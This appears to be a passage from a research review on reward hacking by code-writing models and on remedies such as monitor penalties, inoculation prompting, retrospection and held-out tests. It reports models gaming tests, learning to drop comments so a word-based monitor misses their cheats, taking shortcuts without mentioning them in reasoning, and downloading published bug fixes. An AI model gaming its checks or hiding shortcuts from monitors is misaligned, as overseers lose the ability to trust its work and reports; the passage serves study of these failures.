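A more accurate monitor didn't always do better. With one that was right 90% of the time, hacking still averaged 15%, because one of the three runs learned the hack. Passing earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. The monitor missed a tenth of the hacks, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earned at most 0.5. By the inequality above, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 to make a hack earn less than an honest failure. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest programs that the monitor flags by mistake.

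The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that the hack was wanted and removed that instruction afterwards. The model is meant to associate the hack with the instruction and stop hacking once the instruction is gone. This gave only partial protection, since some runs rarely hacked when tested while others had learned the hack almost completely. Each method had only three runs, so these comparisons show which outcomes are possible more reliably than how often they occur.

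### Penalties that teach concealment

A model can reduce a penalty by cheating less or by making its cheating harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues saw a model hide its cheating when they used a monitor based only on the words in the final files. The monitor worked fairly well at first, partly because most of the cheating programs named the shortcut in a comment, but the model then learned to omit such comments. During steps 121 to 240, 46% of its passing programs in training were cheats, and the monitor gave 339 of 344 cheats a score below 0.5. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

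The model escaped the word-based monitor without access to its internal activations. Another simple monitor, which also lacked that access, resisted evasion by checking features such as whether the code contained the visible tests' expected outputs. Used as a penalty, it held cheating to 1.2% of passing programs over a similar number of training steps. Deleting comments doesn't defeat this check, because the stored answer has to stay in the code for the program to pass.

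A model's written reasoning is even easier to change than its comments, since the model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

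Some penalties for cheating may still work. HackTrace's penalty also rewards a model for evading the monitor, but the monitor remained accurate in training of up to 360 steps. Jiang and colleagues tested the monitor as a penalty on only one model and didn't try attacks designed to defeat it. It is safer to judge the result with checks that the penalty didn't use, such as hidden tests and a separate reader of the code, even though judge models miss some hacks.

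### Asking the agent to check its own search

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested retrospection, a step in which the agent criticises its own search before continuing. This changes the agent without any training. Some versions triggered retrospection at random, and others triggered it when the visible score jumped. A jump is a sensible trigger because an exploit often raises the score more than an ordinary improvement does.

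On KernelBench, the rate of reward hacking was 78.5% without retrospection. Two of the four versions of retrospection lowered it to 61.5% and 59.1%, and the other two gave no improvement. If each of the three models ran each of the 43 tasks once, these drops are about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even for the best of four versions. But in this study a kernel counted as a hack whenever it was faster in isolation and didn't speed up training. An agent that became more cautious and found fewer isolated speedups could therefore lower the rate without making training any faster.

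Retrospection did not consistently reduce the rate on the ALE-Bench contest problems. The rate was 44.1% without retrospection and between 39.8% and 64.8% with it. Small differences mean little with only ten problems, but the 64.8% result suggests that self-criticism can increase the rate, perhaps because an agent asked to explain a high score just looks for more ways to raise it.

Developers can also change the model before reinforcement learning begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the MiMo model tended early on to hack rewards, including by downloading published fixes for the bugs it was supposed to repair. Its developers responded by combining examples of desired behaviour in an earlier training stage with cleaned task environments, adversarial screening and audits during training. Because these measures were used together, a fall in hacking wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

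### Choosing a remedy uses up the held-out tests

When developers compare these remedies on held-out results and keep the best one, that remedy's result is partly due to luck, just as when they choose between versions of a model.

Suppose a developer tries ten remedies that have no effect. Each time, 53 kernels win on the visible tests, and each winner has a 30% chance of failing to transfer. The measured failure rate will vary by about 6 percentage points between remedies by chance. The lowest of the ten rates will average about 20%, which looks like a cut of a third. If the developer repeats the experiment with that remedy, the expected rate is 30% again.

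More runs would reduce this kind of luck, but the remedy can also overfit to the particular held-out tests. If the held-out grid is always 192 cells wide, a developer who keeps adjusting the visible tests until the gap closes will favour changes that help at 192, and the resulting kernels may still be slow at 200.

Held-out results become less reliable as the developer uses them to make more choices. By the union bound used earlier, trusting one program's score to within a tenth of the range takes about 150 independent tests, and trusting the best of ten candidates fixed in advance takes about 265. A large held-out set can therefore remain reliable through a few choices, especially if the developer limits the feedback from each one. A single configuration per task is too little for that, and its result becomes less informative with each further round of adjustment.

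The usual solution is to keep two held-out sets, one for choosing the remedy and one that nobody looks at until the choice is final. Srikanth and colleagues did something similar when they let one agent rewrite another. They measured the drop in reward hacking on kernel tasks that they had not used to choose the rewrites.
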